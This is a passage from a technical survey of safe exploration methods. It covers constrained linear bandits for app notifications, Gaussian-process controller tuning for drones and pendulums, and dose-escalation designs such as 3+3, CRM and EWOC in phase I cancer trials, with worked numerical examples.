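The second step lacks the guarantee that makes ordinary UCB work. In ordinary UCB, the upper bound of the chosen action is, with high probability, at least the true reward of the best action. Here the safety check may exclude the best action, and the remaining ones may look no better than the baseline. The learner might then stop exploring before it has enough data to allow the best action.

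Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by widening the confidence set for reward but not the one for harm. The widening factor is 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), which is 101 for the app. A cautious mixture of the baseline and the best action then has an upper bound at least as high as the best action's true reward. If the learner picks another action, its upper bound must be at least as high as the mixture's, so the usual argument for UCB applies.

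The wide intervals also make the learner explore more, which raises the bound on its regret. With high probability, regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with d√T without the safety rule. For five features and 250,000 rounds, d√T is 2,500. The factor for the app is 51, which gives 127,500. A learner that always sends the baseline can lose at most 0.5 a round, or 125,000 in all, so at this horizon the guarantee is no better than always sending the baseline. Over 25 million rounds the guarantee becomes useful, at about 1.3 million compared with 12.5 million for the baseline.

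If the learner doesn't know the reward and harm of the baseline exactly, it first has to play the baseline for a while to estimate them. With several limits, such as one on opt-outs and one on complaints, the smallest safety gap determines the bound.

Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with safe Thompson sampling, an earlier method that picks random weights near its current estimate and takes the best certified action for those weights. The proved regret of safe Thompson sampling is of order d^1.5·√T/τ when the baseline does no harm. In simulations with ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB had lower regret at every limit, and learning was hardest at the tightest limit. Each result was an average over only ten runs.

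### How much regret the limit forces

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of two amounts:

- d√T/(8e²), which any learner pays, with or without the limit;
- (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²), which comes from the limit.

The number of rounds must be at least 168e/(1 − r₀) times the larger amount, or about 217,500 for the app. The table uses five features, 250,000 rounds and a baseline reward of 0.5. The last column gives the order of the guarantee for LC-LUCB, without constants and logarithms.

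| Safety gap | Least regret from learning | Least regret from the limit | Guarantee for LC-LUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 2.4 | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 9.5 | 27,500 |
| 0.02 | 42 | 60 | 65,000 |
| 0.01 | 42 | 238 | 127,500 |

The proof compares two worlds in which an action is a set of proportions, such as two thirds of one option and one third of another, and the limit applies to the mixture. Three options matter. With the numbers for the app, they are:

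| Option | Reward | Opt-out rate in world A | Opt-out rate in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Risky | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Doubtful | 0.71 | 4% | 1% |

In world A, the best mixture is two thirds baseline and one third risky, which has an opt-out rate of exactly 2% and a reward of 0.67. In world B, the doubtful option is as safe as the baseline and earns more, so the learner should replace the baseline with it, which raises the reward to 0.81. To do well in both worlds, the learner has to find out which one it is in, and it can do so only by trying the doubtful option.

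The proof assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two opt-out rates differ by 0.03, so the learner must use the doubtful option at least about 1,100 times on average. In world A, each use loses 0.29, because the learner would have gained more by using that part of the limit on the risky option. The total loss is about 317, which is more than the minimum of 238 that the theorem guarantees.

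The figure would be much smaller for an actual app, because opting out is a yes-or-no outcome, and at rates of a few percent it varies far less than the proof assumes. The same calculation with rates of 4% and 1% gives about 19 uses and a loss of about 5.5. The larger figure suits noisier measures of harm, where random variation is as large as the whole range of possible averages.

The loss grows quickly as the safety gap shrinks, because halving the gap quadruples the second amount. At the smallest gap the theorem covers, about 4.7/√T, regret is at least (1 − r₀)T/457, so it grows in proportion to time, as it does when the learner can't test at all. With a gap of zero, even the shortest step in an unknown direction might break the rule, so the learner has to stay with the baseline.

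How the loss grows for a fixed gap is less clear. In the lower bound, the loss due to the limit stays at 238 however long the learner plays, and the loss due to ordinary learning exceeds it after about 8 million rounds. In the guarantee for LC-LUCB, the gap multiplies a term that grows with √T. Pacchiano and colleagues left open whether the squared gap in their lower bound is the right dependence.

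A later paper, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025), studies a harder problem, in which an opponent sets the rewards but not the harms. It proves that regret must then be at least of order Δ√T/g + √(ωT), where Δ measures how far the rewards of the baseline and the best safe strategy typically differ in a round, and ω is the best safe strategy's average loss. The paper's harm limit applies to the learner's lottery over actions, so the learner can meet it even if the actions are unrelated.

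In this problem, √T does get divided by the gap. With a gap of 0.01 and 250,000 rounds, the first term is of order 25,000 if Δ is 0.5 and 2,500 if Δ is 0.05. It disappears if the baseline always does as well as the best safe strategy, much like the penalty for Zonlex when its old page is nearly the best. Their algorithm's guarantee matches the first term in its dependence on Δ, the gap and T, but has an extra factor of 1/g in the second term, which they think a better proof or algorithm could remove. The result doesn't settle the question that Pacchiano and colleagues left open, because an opponent can make learning harder than fixed averages do.

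### Limits on harm and minimum rewards

The earliest of these methods explored first and optimised later. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, give the example of a power company that sets prices to manage demand and must never overload the grid. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts with random actions from a small set that is safe for any weights of plausible size, then switches to choosing the most promising action it can certify as safe.

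Regret over T rounds grows like √T if the best action lies inside the limit by a known margin, but the guarantee weakens to T^⅔ if the best action lies exactly on the limit. Over 250,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this raises the bound on regret from 500 to about 4,000. The best action is often on the limit, because a company that gains from sending more notifications will send as many as the limit allows.

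The problem is easier when the rule sets a minimum reward instead of a maximum harm. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, the expected reward in every round may fall below the baseline's by at most a fixed amount. The learner can use this allowance to explore, but can't carry any unused part into later rounds. The best action always satisfies such a rule because it has the highest reward. Only poor actions can break it, and once the learner has learned enough, it has no reason to choose actions near the limit.

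Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, show that regret under such a rule can still grow like √T apart from logarithmic factors, as it does without the rule. When their learner can't certify that a promising action meets the minimum reward, it plays the baseline with a small random change that keeps the reward above that minimum. These fallback rounds give information about other actions, which showing the old page didn't do for Zonlex. The learner needs at most on the order of log T fallback rounds, while the guarantee for the earlier algorithm was of order √T. Moradipari and colleagues also adapt one of their algorithms to the limit that Amani and colleagues studied, and reduce the regret there to about √T.

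All these rules concern averages. A drug whose average toxicity is acceptable may still poison some patients, especially if high doses have less predictable effects. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) require the actual harm in each round to stay below the limit with high probability. The learner chooses a dose between 0 and 1 for each patient. The benefit, the harm and their random variation all grow with the dose along a known curve.

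This learner needs no baseline, because a dose of zero is always safe. It also avoids the problem of weak signals. If a small dose has 1% of the full effect, the random variation is also 1% as large, so dividing the result by 0.01 estimates the full dose's effect as precisely as a full-dose trial would. Regret is of order d√T, the same as without a limit. But this depends on knowing the curve and on variation that shrinks with the dose. A blood test error of the same size at every dose would make small doses less informative.

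### What a learner gains from small violations

Pessimistic methods avoid an action until the data show that it is safe, so they need a known safe action to start from and may take a long time to move away from it. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, ask how much a learner gains if it may sometimes exceed the limit. Their algorithm picks the action with the highest possible reward among all those that could still be safe given the data.

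They count regret and violations separately. Each round over the limit adds its excess to the violation total, and unusually safe rounds subtract nothing. Ignoring constants, their algorithm has regret of order log²T over T rounds and violations of order √T, leaving out logarithmic factors in the latter. Over 250,000 rounds, these are about 155 and 500. A violation total of 500 is an average excess of 0.2 percentage points per round, so the opt-out rate would average at most 2.2% instead of 2%. Over 25 million rounds, the average excess would be 0.02 points.

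No method can keep both total regret and total violations small on every problem. Chen and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which at least one of them is at least of order √T. This is true even for problems where regret would grow only logarithmically if the learner knew the limits in advance.

A rough calculation shows where the √T comes from. Suppose the best action lies on the limit. After t rounds, the learner's estimate of the limit is off by about 1/√t, so the learner stops short of the limit or goes past it by about that much. Over T rounds these errors add up to about 2√T, or 1,000 for the app. Stopping short loses reward, and going past the limit does extra harm.

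Exceeding the limit by less than some small amount ε may not matter. The learner's error falls below ε after about 1/ε² rounds, or 10,000 rounds when ε is 0.01. Chen and colleagues show that regret and violations are both of order log²T if only the excess beyond ε counts.

Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, found the same trade-off in a fairness problem. A film website recommends films to its users and must ensure that each provider earns a minimum revenue. For some problems, the sum of regret and shortfalls must be at least of order √T. One of their algorithms has regret of order log²T and shortfalls of order √T, and the other has the reverse. The conflict arises only when the best policy gives some provider exactly the minimum. If every provider earns more than that under the best policy, the first algorithm's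 regret and shortfalls are both of order log²T.

Chen and colleagues argue that small violations are acceptable because limits are rarely exact. If doctors consider a certain fall in a liver-function score safe, a slightly larger fall has almost the same effect on the patient. Engineers also build in wide safety margins. Chen and colleagues accept occasional large violations too, because they think these don't matter for a system's long-run operation.

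That argument is weaker for harm that lasts. The largest violations tend to come early, when the learner has the least data. An optimistic learner might begin with a schedule that makes half of its users opt out, and the company can't send those users any more notifications, even if the learner later stays within the limit. That early violation would barely raise the average excess over 250,000 rounds.

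### Naming the best safe notification

A company may want to run a trial first and then choose one notification permanently. The relevant measure is then the number of queries it needs to find the best safe action. Chen and colleagues mention 2022 work by Camilleri and others on this problem in the linear model. In that work, the learner may query unsafe actions during the trial, and only its final choice has to be safe.

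With that freedom, the task is in the worst case no harder than finding the best action without a limit, apart from a small factor. Each trial shows both whether the user opened the app and whether the user opted out, so the company can use the same trials to measure both. If the company has five unrelated notifications and wants every average to within one percentage point, with a 5% chance of any error, a standard bound gives about 26,500 trials of each notification to measure engagement alone, and about 30,000 to measure opt-outs as well. The task is also no easier in the worst case, because all five notifications may be safe, and the company would then still have to find the best of all five.

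The company needs fewer queries here because it exposes users to harm. If one of the five notifications makes half of its recipients opt out, a trial of this size loses 15,000 users to that notification alone. A company that may send only certified notifications can't query the other four, so it is back in the impossible case.

Even if the learner can choose any query, its final answer can be safe only up to some precision. With a limit of 2%, a notification with an opt-out rate of 2% is allowed but one with a rate of 2.01% is not. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 21 million trials. In *Safely Optimal* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Das, Azize and Basu show that finding the exact best safe policy is statistically unstable, so they look for a safe policy whose reward is within a small distance ε of the best.

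Das and colleagues prove lower bounds on the number of queries this task requires under several limits at once, for both unrelated actions and linear models. Earlier work had such a bound only for a single best action under one limit. Their algorithm, PRUNE, chooses which actions to query next by putting its current estimates into the formula for the lower bound. As the permitted chance of error goes to zero, it needs no more queries than the lower bound requires.

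### When the linear model is wrong

If notifications are unrelated and each one must be safe, the company never finds out which notifications are harmless beyond those it already knows are safe, and its loss grows for as long as it uses the app. If the linear model is right and the safety gap is not too small, the company can still find out, but it takes longer and loses some engagement while it takes small steps. It learns from those steps by assuming that the effect of a step is proportional to its length.

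The safety guarantee also depends on that assumption. Suppose the opt-out rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each extra message up to three a day, but jumps to 10% at four or more because people lose patience. A linear model fitted to tests of one to three messages a day predicts a rate of 1.4% at five. The learner may therefore certify five messages a day as safe and go straight there, where the actual rate is five times the limit.

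For curved relationships, the method fails even when the learner knows the general shape, because moving halfway to a new action need not add half the harm. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore use only the weaker rule on lotteries for nonlinear models. To keep a limit on every single action, a learner can instead assume that harm changes smoothly, but each test then gives information only about nearby settings.

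## A drone tuned in flight without leaving its known safe settings

A quadrotor holds its position by correcting itself many times a second, and a few numbers called gains determine how strongly it corrects. Good gains move it quickly and smoothly to a new position, while bad ones can make it unstable and crash it. Engineers usually calculate the first gains from a mathematical model, then adjust them by hand on the real machine. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) instead let an algorithm choose the gains for each test flight, under the rule that no flight may perform below a fixed threshold.

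This is a per-step constraint, because a good flight can't make up for a crash. As with the notifications, the learner could never try anything new if the settings were unrelated. The assumption that links them here is smoothness, meaning that similar gains lead to similar flights.

### Thirty flights

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Its on-board controller is proprietary, so the researchers had no accurate model of how it would respond. They tuned two gains for movement in one direction, one that multiplies the drone's distance from its target and one that multiplies its speed. In each test the drone had to move one metre, and it scored higher if it had smaller errors and used less control effort over five seconds.

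The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash. Both gains started at −0.4, which kept the drone stable but performed poorly. Lowering them further made it unstable.

After 30 flights, the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight had scored below the threshold. The first few flights used gains very close to the starting ones. Later flights used gains that were more spread out, and the last ones used gains clustered around the best. A standard algorithm without a safety rule would have started with both gains at 0.1, where its predictions were most uncertain, and made the drone unstable.

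### How one test certifies its neighbours

The method is a version of SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues developed in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. It uses a Gaussian process, which turns noisy measurements into an estimated curve with a band of uncertainty around it. Each measurement narrows the band at the tested setting and, to a lesser degree, at nearby ones. The user chooses a length scale in advance, which sets how quickly this effect fades with distance.

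The original version also needs an upper limit on how fast the score can change from one setting to the next. In every round it does the following:

1. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on the score of each setting.
2. It takes the lower bound of each safe setting and subtracts the most that the score could fall on the way to a new setting. If the result is still at or above the threshold, the new setting is safe too.
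3. It marks the safe settings that may be the best, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as every safe setting's lower bound.
4. It marks the safe settings that may enlarge the safe set. A setting qualifies if a score at its upper bound would certify at least one more setting.
5. It tests the marked setting with the widest band.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the score at setting 3 is at least 5, everything from 0.5 to 5.5 is safe. If a test at 5.5 then shows a score of at least 1, the learner can go on to 6.

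The fourth step makes the learner test settings that are too poor to use. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler learner that always tests the most promising safe setting. On 100 random functions, the simpler learner had higher regret on average, because it sometimes skipped poor settings at the edge of the safe set and so never found the better ones beyond them. In another test, the algorithms chose among electrode configurations using recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries. Both cautious learners explored much of what they could safely reach, while a learner without a safety rule soon chose a configuration below the safety threshold.

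Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the limit on the rate of change, which is hard to know in practice. Their version treats a setting as safe if its own lower bound, two standard deviations below the estimate, is above the threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to safety measures that are separate from performance, such as a limit on speed.

### The best setting within reach

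The reachable safe set contains every setting that the learner can ever certify by starting from known safe settings and testing only certified ones. The set starts as the known safe settings and grows in rounds. Each round adds every setting that the learner could certify if it knew the scores of all settings already in the set to within a small error ε. The rounds end when there is nothing to add.

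Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and the learner eventually identifies a setting whose score is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set. The number of tests this takes grows with the size of that set and, apart from slower-growing factors, with 1/ε². The theorem doesn't guarantee finding the best safe setting overall. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm whose score estimates are accurate only to within ε can certify any setting outside the reachable set as safe, so further tests don't help.

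The theorem also requires wider bands than engineers normally use. With bands of two standard deviations, a setting at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being below the threshold. Thirty independent tests there would have about a 50% chance of at least one failure. The drone's risk was probably lower, because the algorithm also tested settings well inside the safe set, but its clean record is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest.

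### Two separate safe regions

In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) use SafeOpt to reduce dangerous pressure pulsations in gas-turbine combustors. They illustrate SafeOpt's main limitation with an invented problem that has one setting, which ranges from 0 to 16. The learner wants to minimise one quantity that depends on this setting while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit of about 4. The harm is acceptable from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, but rises to about 5.3 in between.

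The learner starts in the first region and safely finds the lowest cost there, about 101, at a setting of about 7.5. The best safe setting is 14, in the second region, with a cost of about −155. After 30 tests, the learner has not found the second region.

More tests in the first region would not help the learner reach 12.5. To certify that setting from the first region, the learner would have to show that harm can't rise above the limit over the whole distance. The same calculation would certify every setting in between, including 10.8, where harm is well above the limit. So if the assumed maximum rate of change is correct, the learner can never cross the gap. The version in the demonstration uses the uncertainty band instead of this maximum rate, but tests in the first region hardly narrow the band as far away as 12.5.

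By the two-worlds argument, no permitted test can show whether the second region exists. The learner permanently loses about 256 on every use and has no way to notice. A single known safe setting near 14 would solve the problem, as Dharmaputra and colleagues note, but that information would have to come from elsewhere, such as a simulation or an expert.

### Where exploration stops

The learner can also stop inside a single safe region. The distance it can move after one test depends on how smooth it assumes the score to be and how far the tested score is above the threshold.

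For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a length scale of 0.05 and assumed that untested scores vary around the threshold with a fixed standard deviation. If the learner knows exactly how one setting scores, and that score is one standard deviation above the threshold, it can certify settings up to 0.016 away, or about two steps on the grid of gains. A score two standard deviations above the threshold extends this distance to 0.031, and four extends it to 0.053. If the score is exactly at the threshold, the learner can't certify any other setting, so the threshold has to be lower than the starting controller's performance, just as the notification system needed a safety gap above zero.

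A long stretch of barely safe settings can also stop the learner. In the earlier example, where the score can change by 2 per unit, suppose settings are 0.1 apart and the learner knows scores to within 0.1. It needs a score of at least 0.3 to move to the next setting. If scores along the stretch are only 0.2, every setting on it is safe, but the learner can't get across. With settings 0.02 apart and an error of 0.05, a score of 0.09 would be enough, so the learner could cross. More precise testing helps here, unlike at the gap between 9 and 12.5.

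Assuming a smoother function also lets the learner move faster, but it may make the safety calculation wrong. In the next table, the true length scale is 0.05, and the learner has one exact score, which is one standard deviation above the threshold. In every row, the learner calculates about a 2% chance that the score at the farthest certified setting is below the threshold.

| Assumed length scale | Farthest certified setting | True chance of a score below the threshold there |
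|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.004 | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.063 | 35% |

With the shortest length scale, the learner never leaves its starting point, because the grid has no other setting within 0.004 of it. With the longest, it moves four times as far as it should, and about one in three of its boldest tests would break the rule. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions, such as short length scales, even though the learner will then need more flights.

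As with the notifications, the learner can't easily check the assumption from its own tests, because the score may drop sharply just outside the tested region.

### Starting a risky test and interrupting it

SafeOpt treats each test as a single event in which the learner chooses the gains, the drone flies, and a score comes back. But a flight lasts several seconds, and someone watching it can often see trouble coming. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses that warning time to search outside the first safe region. Its algorithm starts a test with a controller it hasn't certified, monitors the machine, and switches to a known safe controller if the machine gets too close to danger.

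To do this, the algorithm has to know from which positions and speeds a backup controller can still recover. It works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting position until it has explored the first safe region.
2. It starts certified controllers from other positions and speeds, and learns from which of them each controller is safe.
3. It tries untested controllers anywhere in the range. If the machine reaches the border of the states from which a backup is known to work, the backup takes over.

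If an untested controller finishes without an interruption, the algorithm adds it to the safe set and explores around it with SafeOpt.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. After 20 tests in the first stage and 100 in the second, the algorithm began the wider search. The backup had to interrupt most of the tests in the wider search, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region, with a slightly better controller than any in the first region. The pole did not fall in any run.

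Baumann and colleagues also ran a method that discourages failures but doesn't forbid them. It found a similar controller after 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. Part of its speed came from a longer length scale, which they gave it so that it would explore faster. For this pendulum, avoiding all failures therefore took at least a hundred extra tests, and the result was slightly better than what SafeOpt had already found.

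GoSafe avoids the two-worlds argument because the start of a risky test is itself a query, and its outcome can depend on whether a second safe region exists. This works only if danger builds up gradually, sensors can detect it, and a backup can work from wherever the machine is at that moment. A drug that a patient has already swallowed doesn't meet the last condition, and neither do mistakes that no backup can interrupt.

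The measurements must also be frequent enough. Baumann and colleagues measured the pendulum 50 times a second, while robots typically use 1,000. A pole falling at 5 radians a second moves almost 6 degrees between measurements at 50 a second, and 0.3 degrees at 1,000. When measurements are less frequent, the backup has to take over earlier, so it interrupts more tests that would have ended well.

Even with perfect measurements, GoSafe can miss the best controller. Some good controllers swing the machine widely before it settles. If that swing leaves the region where a backup is known to work, the algorithm interrupts the test before the machine settles. It tries such a controller again only if it later learns that the backup works from more states. Baumann and colleagues therefore guarantee that GoSafe finds the best controller only if that controller's whole path stays inside the region that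 the algorithm can learn safely.

### Choosing the most informative test

SafeOpt tests the marked setting whose score is most uncertain, but a different test may give more information about whether other settings are safe. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that calculates how much each safe test would, on average, reduce uncertainty about whether some other setting is safe. A setting with a 50% chance of being unsafe has one bit of this uncertainty, and a setting with a 1% chance has about 0.08 bits. The algorithm makes a similar calculation for the value of the best safe setting, then runs the test with the largest expected gain from either calculation.

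In a 2024 preprint, Bottero and colleagues ran this method for 100 tests on each of 50 random functions, and it did about as well as SafeOpt. On a function with a long, barely safe stretch between the start and the best setting, SafeOpt crossed quickly only if the user had chosen a suitable limit on the function's rate of change. Bottero's method doesn't need that limit. It kept testing near the stretch until its estimates of the scores there were precise enough to cross.

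The advantage was clearer when some measurements were noisier than others. In problems with four and six settings to tune, the new method found better settings than SafeOpt-like methods in the same number of tests. Those methods did not account for the difference in noise and tested the noisy half of the range as often as the less noisy half, so they stayed closer to their starting point.

The method still can't leave the reachable safe set. Its guarantee also depends on the smoothness assumption and on a constant that is hard to estimate, so engineers usually set the width of the band by hand.

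### Starting from a safe policy

A robot that drives around obstacles needs a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, rather than just a few fixed gains. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, is designed to improve this policy while keeping the expected total harm in each episode, such as one drive, below a budget.

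Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then returned to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy instead of taking the action. With a budget of 25, it can take the action if the harm so far is 10 and the estimate is 12, which total 22, but not if they are 18 and 9, which total 27.

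SOOPER trains the new policy in a model it learns from the real drives. In the model, a drive ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the new policy receives only the reward that the cautious policy could be expected to collect from there. This encourages the new policy to find routes that are both better and safe enough to finish. The new policy also gets a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, so that it learns about actions it can't yet certify as safe.

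Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. They ran the experiment five times. The car met the limit throughout training and, by the end, earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy. In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those in training, SOOPER also met the limit every time and did at least as well as the other methods that met it.

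This limit is weaker than the drone's because it applies to the total harm over each episode, although the learner can't carry unused budget into the next one. To prove that SOOPER approaches the best safe policy, Wendl and colleagues assume that the cautious starting policy has no more expected harm than the best safe policy from any state. Otherwise, SOOPER may reach only the best policy that is safely reachable from its starting policy, just as SafeOpt may reach only the best setting that is safely reachable from its starting settings.

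### Whether better gains exist elsewhere

The drone's safety rule only delays information about settings within the reachable safe set, because the learner eventually gets it from its own flights. Outside that set the loss can be permanent, and thirty safe flights can't show how large it is or whether a separate region of better gains exists.

The best evidence against a separate safe region comes from control theory, which leads engineers to expect a score with a single peak for a simple linear system. The function that Berkenkamp and colleagues measured had roughly that shape, but they measured it only at settings the drone had flown with. Baumann and colleagues also point out that even linear systems can have separate safe regions. To settle the question, someone would need an accurate simulator, a backup controller that could save the drone in mid-flight, or a drone they were willing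 to crash.

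## Raising the dose in first trials of cancer drugs

In a phase I trial, the first trial of a new drug in people, no backup can take over once a patient has absorbed the drug. Doctors therefore have to limit the risk in advance through the dose they choose for each patient.

The traditional aim of a first trial of a cancer drug is to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), which patients in later trials then receive. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) defines the MTD as the dose whose rate of severe side effects is closest to a target fixed in advance, usually between 20% and 35%. A trial typically has 3 to 10 possible doses. *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2020) puts the usual number of patients at 10 to 50.

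Most participants have advanced cancer. Hather and Mackey (2018), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, explain that people who have a good standard treatment are less likely to join, so a trial often includes patients with several types of late-stage cancer. These patients may not all accept the same risk. Someone with metastatic pancreatic cancer may be willing to accept more side effects than someone with newly diagnosed prostate cancer, but a severe side effect counts the same for both.

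Before the trial, its designers list the side effects they consider bad enough to stop a patient's treatment, and set a period, often 28 days, in which to watch for them. A listed event in that period is a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), unless the doctors can rule out the drug as its cause. They often can't tell the effects of the drug from those of the cancer, so some DLTs aren't caused by the drug. Mild side effects don't count, however long they last.

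The dose starts low because nobody knows which doses are too toxic. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials* explains that assigning patients at random across the whole range would give some of them a dose that is too toxic. Doctors assume that toxicity never falls as the dose rises, so if the third dose is safe, the first two are too. But they can't infer from this how much more toxic the fourth might be. With traditional chemotherapy, they also assume that a higher dose works better, so they consider the highest tolerable dose the best.

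### The 3+3 rule

The oldest common method needs no statistical model. In the version that Hather and Mackey describe, it works as follows:

1. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a DLT, the next three receive the next dose up.
2. If one of the three has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose. If none of them has one, the next group goes up.
3. If two or more patients at a dose have DLTs, the dose is too toxic, and nobody receives it again.
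4. The MTD is the highest dose at which at most one patient in six had a DLT. If only three patients have received the dose below the toxic one, three more receive it first, and the trial moves down again if two or more of the six have DLTs.

Suppose a dose causes a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) in a proportion p of patients. The trial moves to the next dose if none of the first three patients has a DLT, or if exactly one does and none of the next three does. The probability of this is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³, which is 0.906 when p is 10%, 0.709 at 20% and 0.494 at 30%. If the first three doses have these DLT rates, the trial reaches the fourth with probability 0.906 × 0.709 × 0.494, or 32%.

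If the fourth dose has a rate of 45% and the target is 30%, the third dose is the right choice. The table gives the results of choosing the dose just below the one where the trial stopped. The extra patients in step 4 can only lower the chosen dose.

| Dose named | True DLT rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9% |
| First | 10% | 26% |
| Second | 20% | 32% |
| Third | 30% | 24% |
| Fourth or higher | 45% or more | 7% |

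The trial ends below the right dose about two thirds of the time, partly because the rule has no explicit target for the toxicity rate. Hather and Mackey cite studies in which its effective target ranged from 19% to 29%, depending on how toxicity rose with the dose. If the target were 20%, the second dose would be right, but the trial would still end there only a third of the time.

These trials also produce little data on the chosen dose. If one of six patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 64%. Hather and Mackey report that researchers now commonly treat another 12 to 18 patients at the maximum tolerated dose before planning the next trial.

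The rule also slows the trial, because each group has to wait for the previous group's results. Zhou and Ji give an example in which three eligible patients arrive during a 28-day wait and the trial has to turn them away. For many such patients, the trial may be the last option, and their disease may be getting worse quickly. Some newer designs use partial results instead of waiting, so a patient who has gone 20 days without a DLT counts as some evidence that the dose is safe.

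### One curve for all the doses

Under the 3+3 rule, doctors judge each dose only by the results at that dose. The continual reassessment method (CRM), which O'Quigley and others proposed in 1990, fits a curve to all the results and updates it after each patient or small group. Doctors first guess the DLT rate at every dose. In a common version that Zhou and Ji describe, the estimated rate at each dose is the guess raised to a power, and this power is the only unknown. A power of 1 leaves the guesses unchanged, a larger power lowers the estimated rate at every dose, and a smaller one raises it.

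Suppose the guessed DLT rates for six doses are 6%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the target is 30%. One of three patients at the third dose has a DLT. Leaving aside earlier patients and prior beliefs, the best-fitting power is 0.68, which puts the rate at the third dose at 33%. The same power raises the estimate for the fifth dose from 40% to 53%, although nobody has taken it. The third dose is now closest to the target, so the next patients receive it too. If three more patients then have no DLT, the power rises to 1.11 and the estimate for the fourth dose falls to 26%, so the trial moves up to that dose.

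Unmodified, the method may jump several doses at once. Designers now usually add safety rules. For example, the trial design in *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (Lee and Ji, 2025) never skips a dose on the way up, never raises the dose while the DLT rate at the current dose exceeds the target, and excludes any dose that is very probably too toxic.

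Aziz and colleagues compared the designs on nine simulated drugs, each with six doses, a target DLT rate of 30% and up to 36 patients per trial. On average, CRM identified the right dose in 56% of trials and 3+3 in 33%. Part of this gap is due to sample size, since 3+3 may use fewer than 36 patients. The simulated 3+3 also seems to raise the dose more readily than the rule above. When the lowest dose had a DLT rate of 30%, the simulated 3+3 stopped at that dose in 30% of trials, while the rule above would stop there in 51%.

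The advantage also depends on the number of doses and the quality of the initial guesses. Hinsley (2019), in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with only three doses and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 rule was right 46% of the time on average, and CRM was right between 36% and 49% of the time, depending on the initial guesses and the size of each group. The choice of design matters less when toxicity rises steeply. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* found that CRM and several rules with larger groups were each right in 76% to 80% of trials on a curve that jumps from 4% to 20% to 71%.

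In *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016) replayed the data from one real trial under 3+3 and under CRM with six sets of guesses. Every method gave the same MTD.

Doctors kept using the 3+3 design long after statisticians had found its faults. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that 74% used it, down from 88% in an earlier review. Its use may have fallen further since. According to OncLive's *Dose Optimization, Evidentiary Bars, and Patient Selection Shape Trial Design* (2026), the statistician Cody Chiuzan of Northwell Health told a workshop that not one protocol in the last two years had used it. This is one reviewer's experience, but the trials from 2020 to 2022 would have been designed several years before those protocols.

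### A cap on the chance of an overdose

CRM treats a dose 10 points too toxic as no worse than one 10 points too mild, but escalation with overdose control (EWOC) treats overdoses as worse. Under the EWOC rule that *GUIP1* describes, the probability that the next patient's dose exceeds the MTD, given all the data so far, must not be above a fixed cap. The patient gets the highest available dose that meets this limit. The cap was 25% in a trial of the lung-cancer drug ceritinib that *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes.

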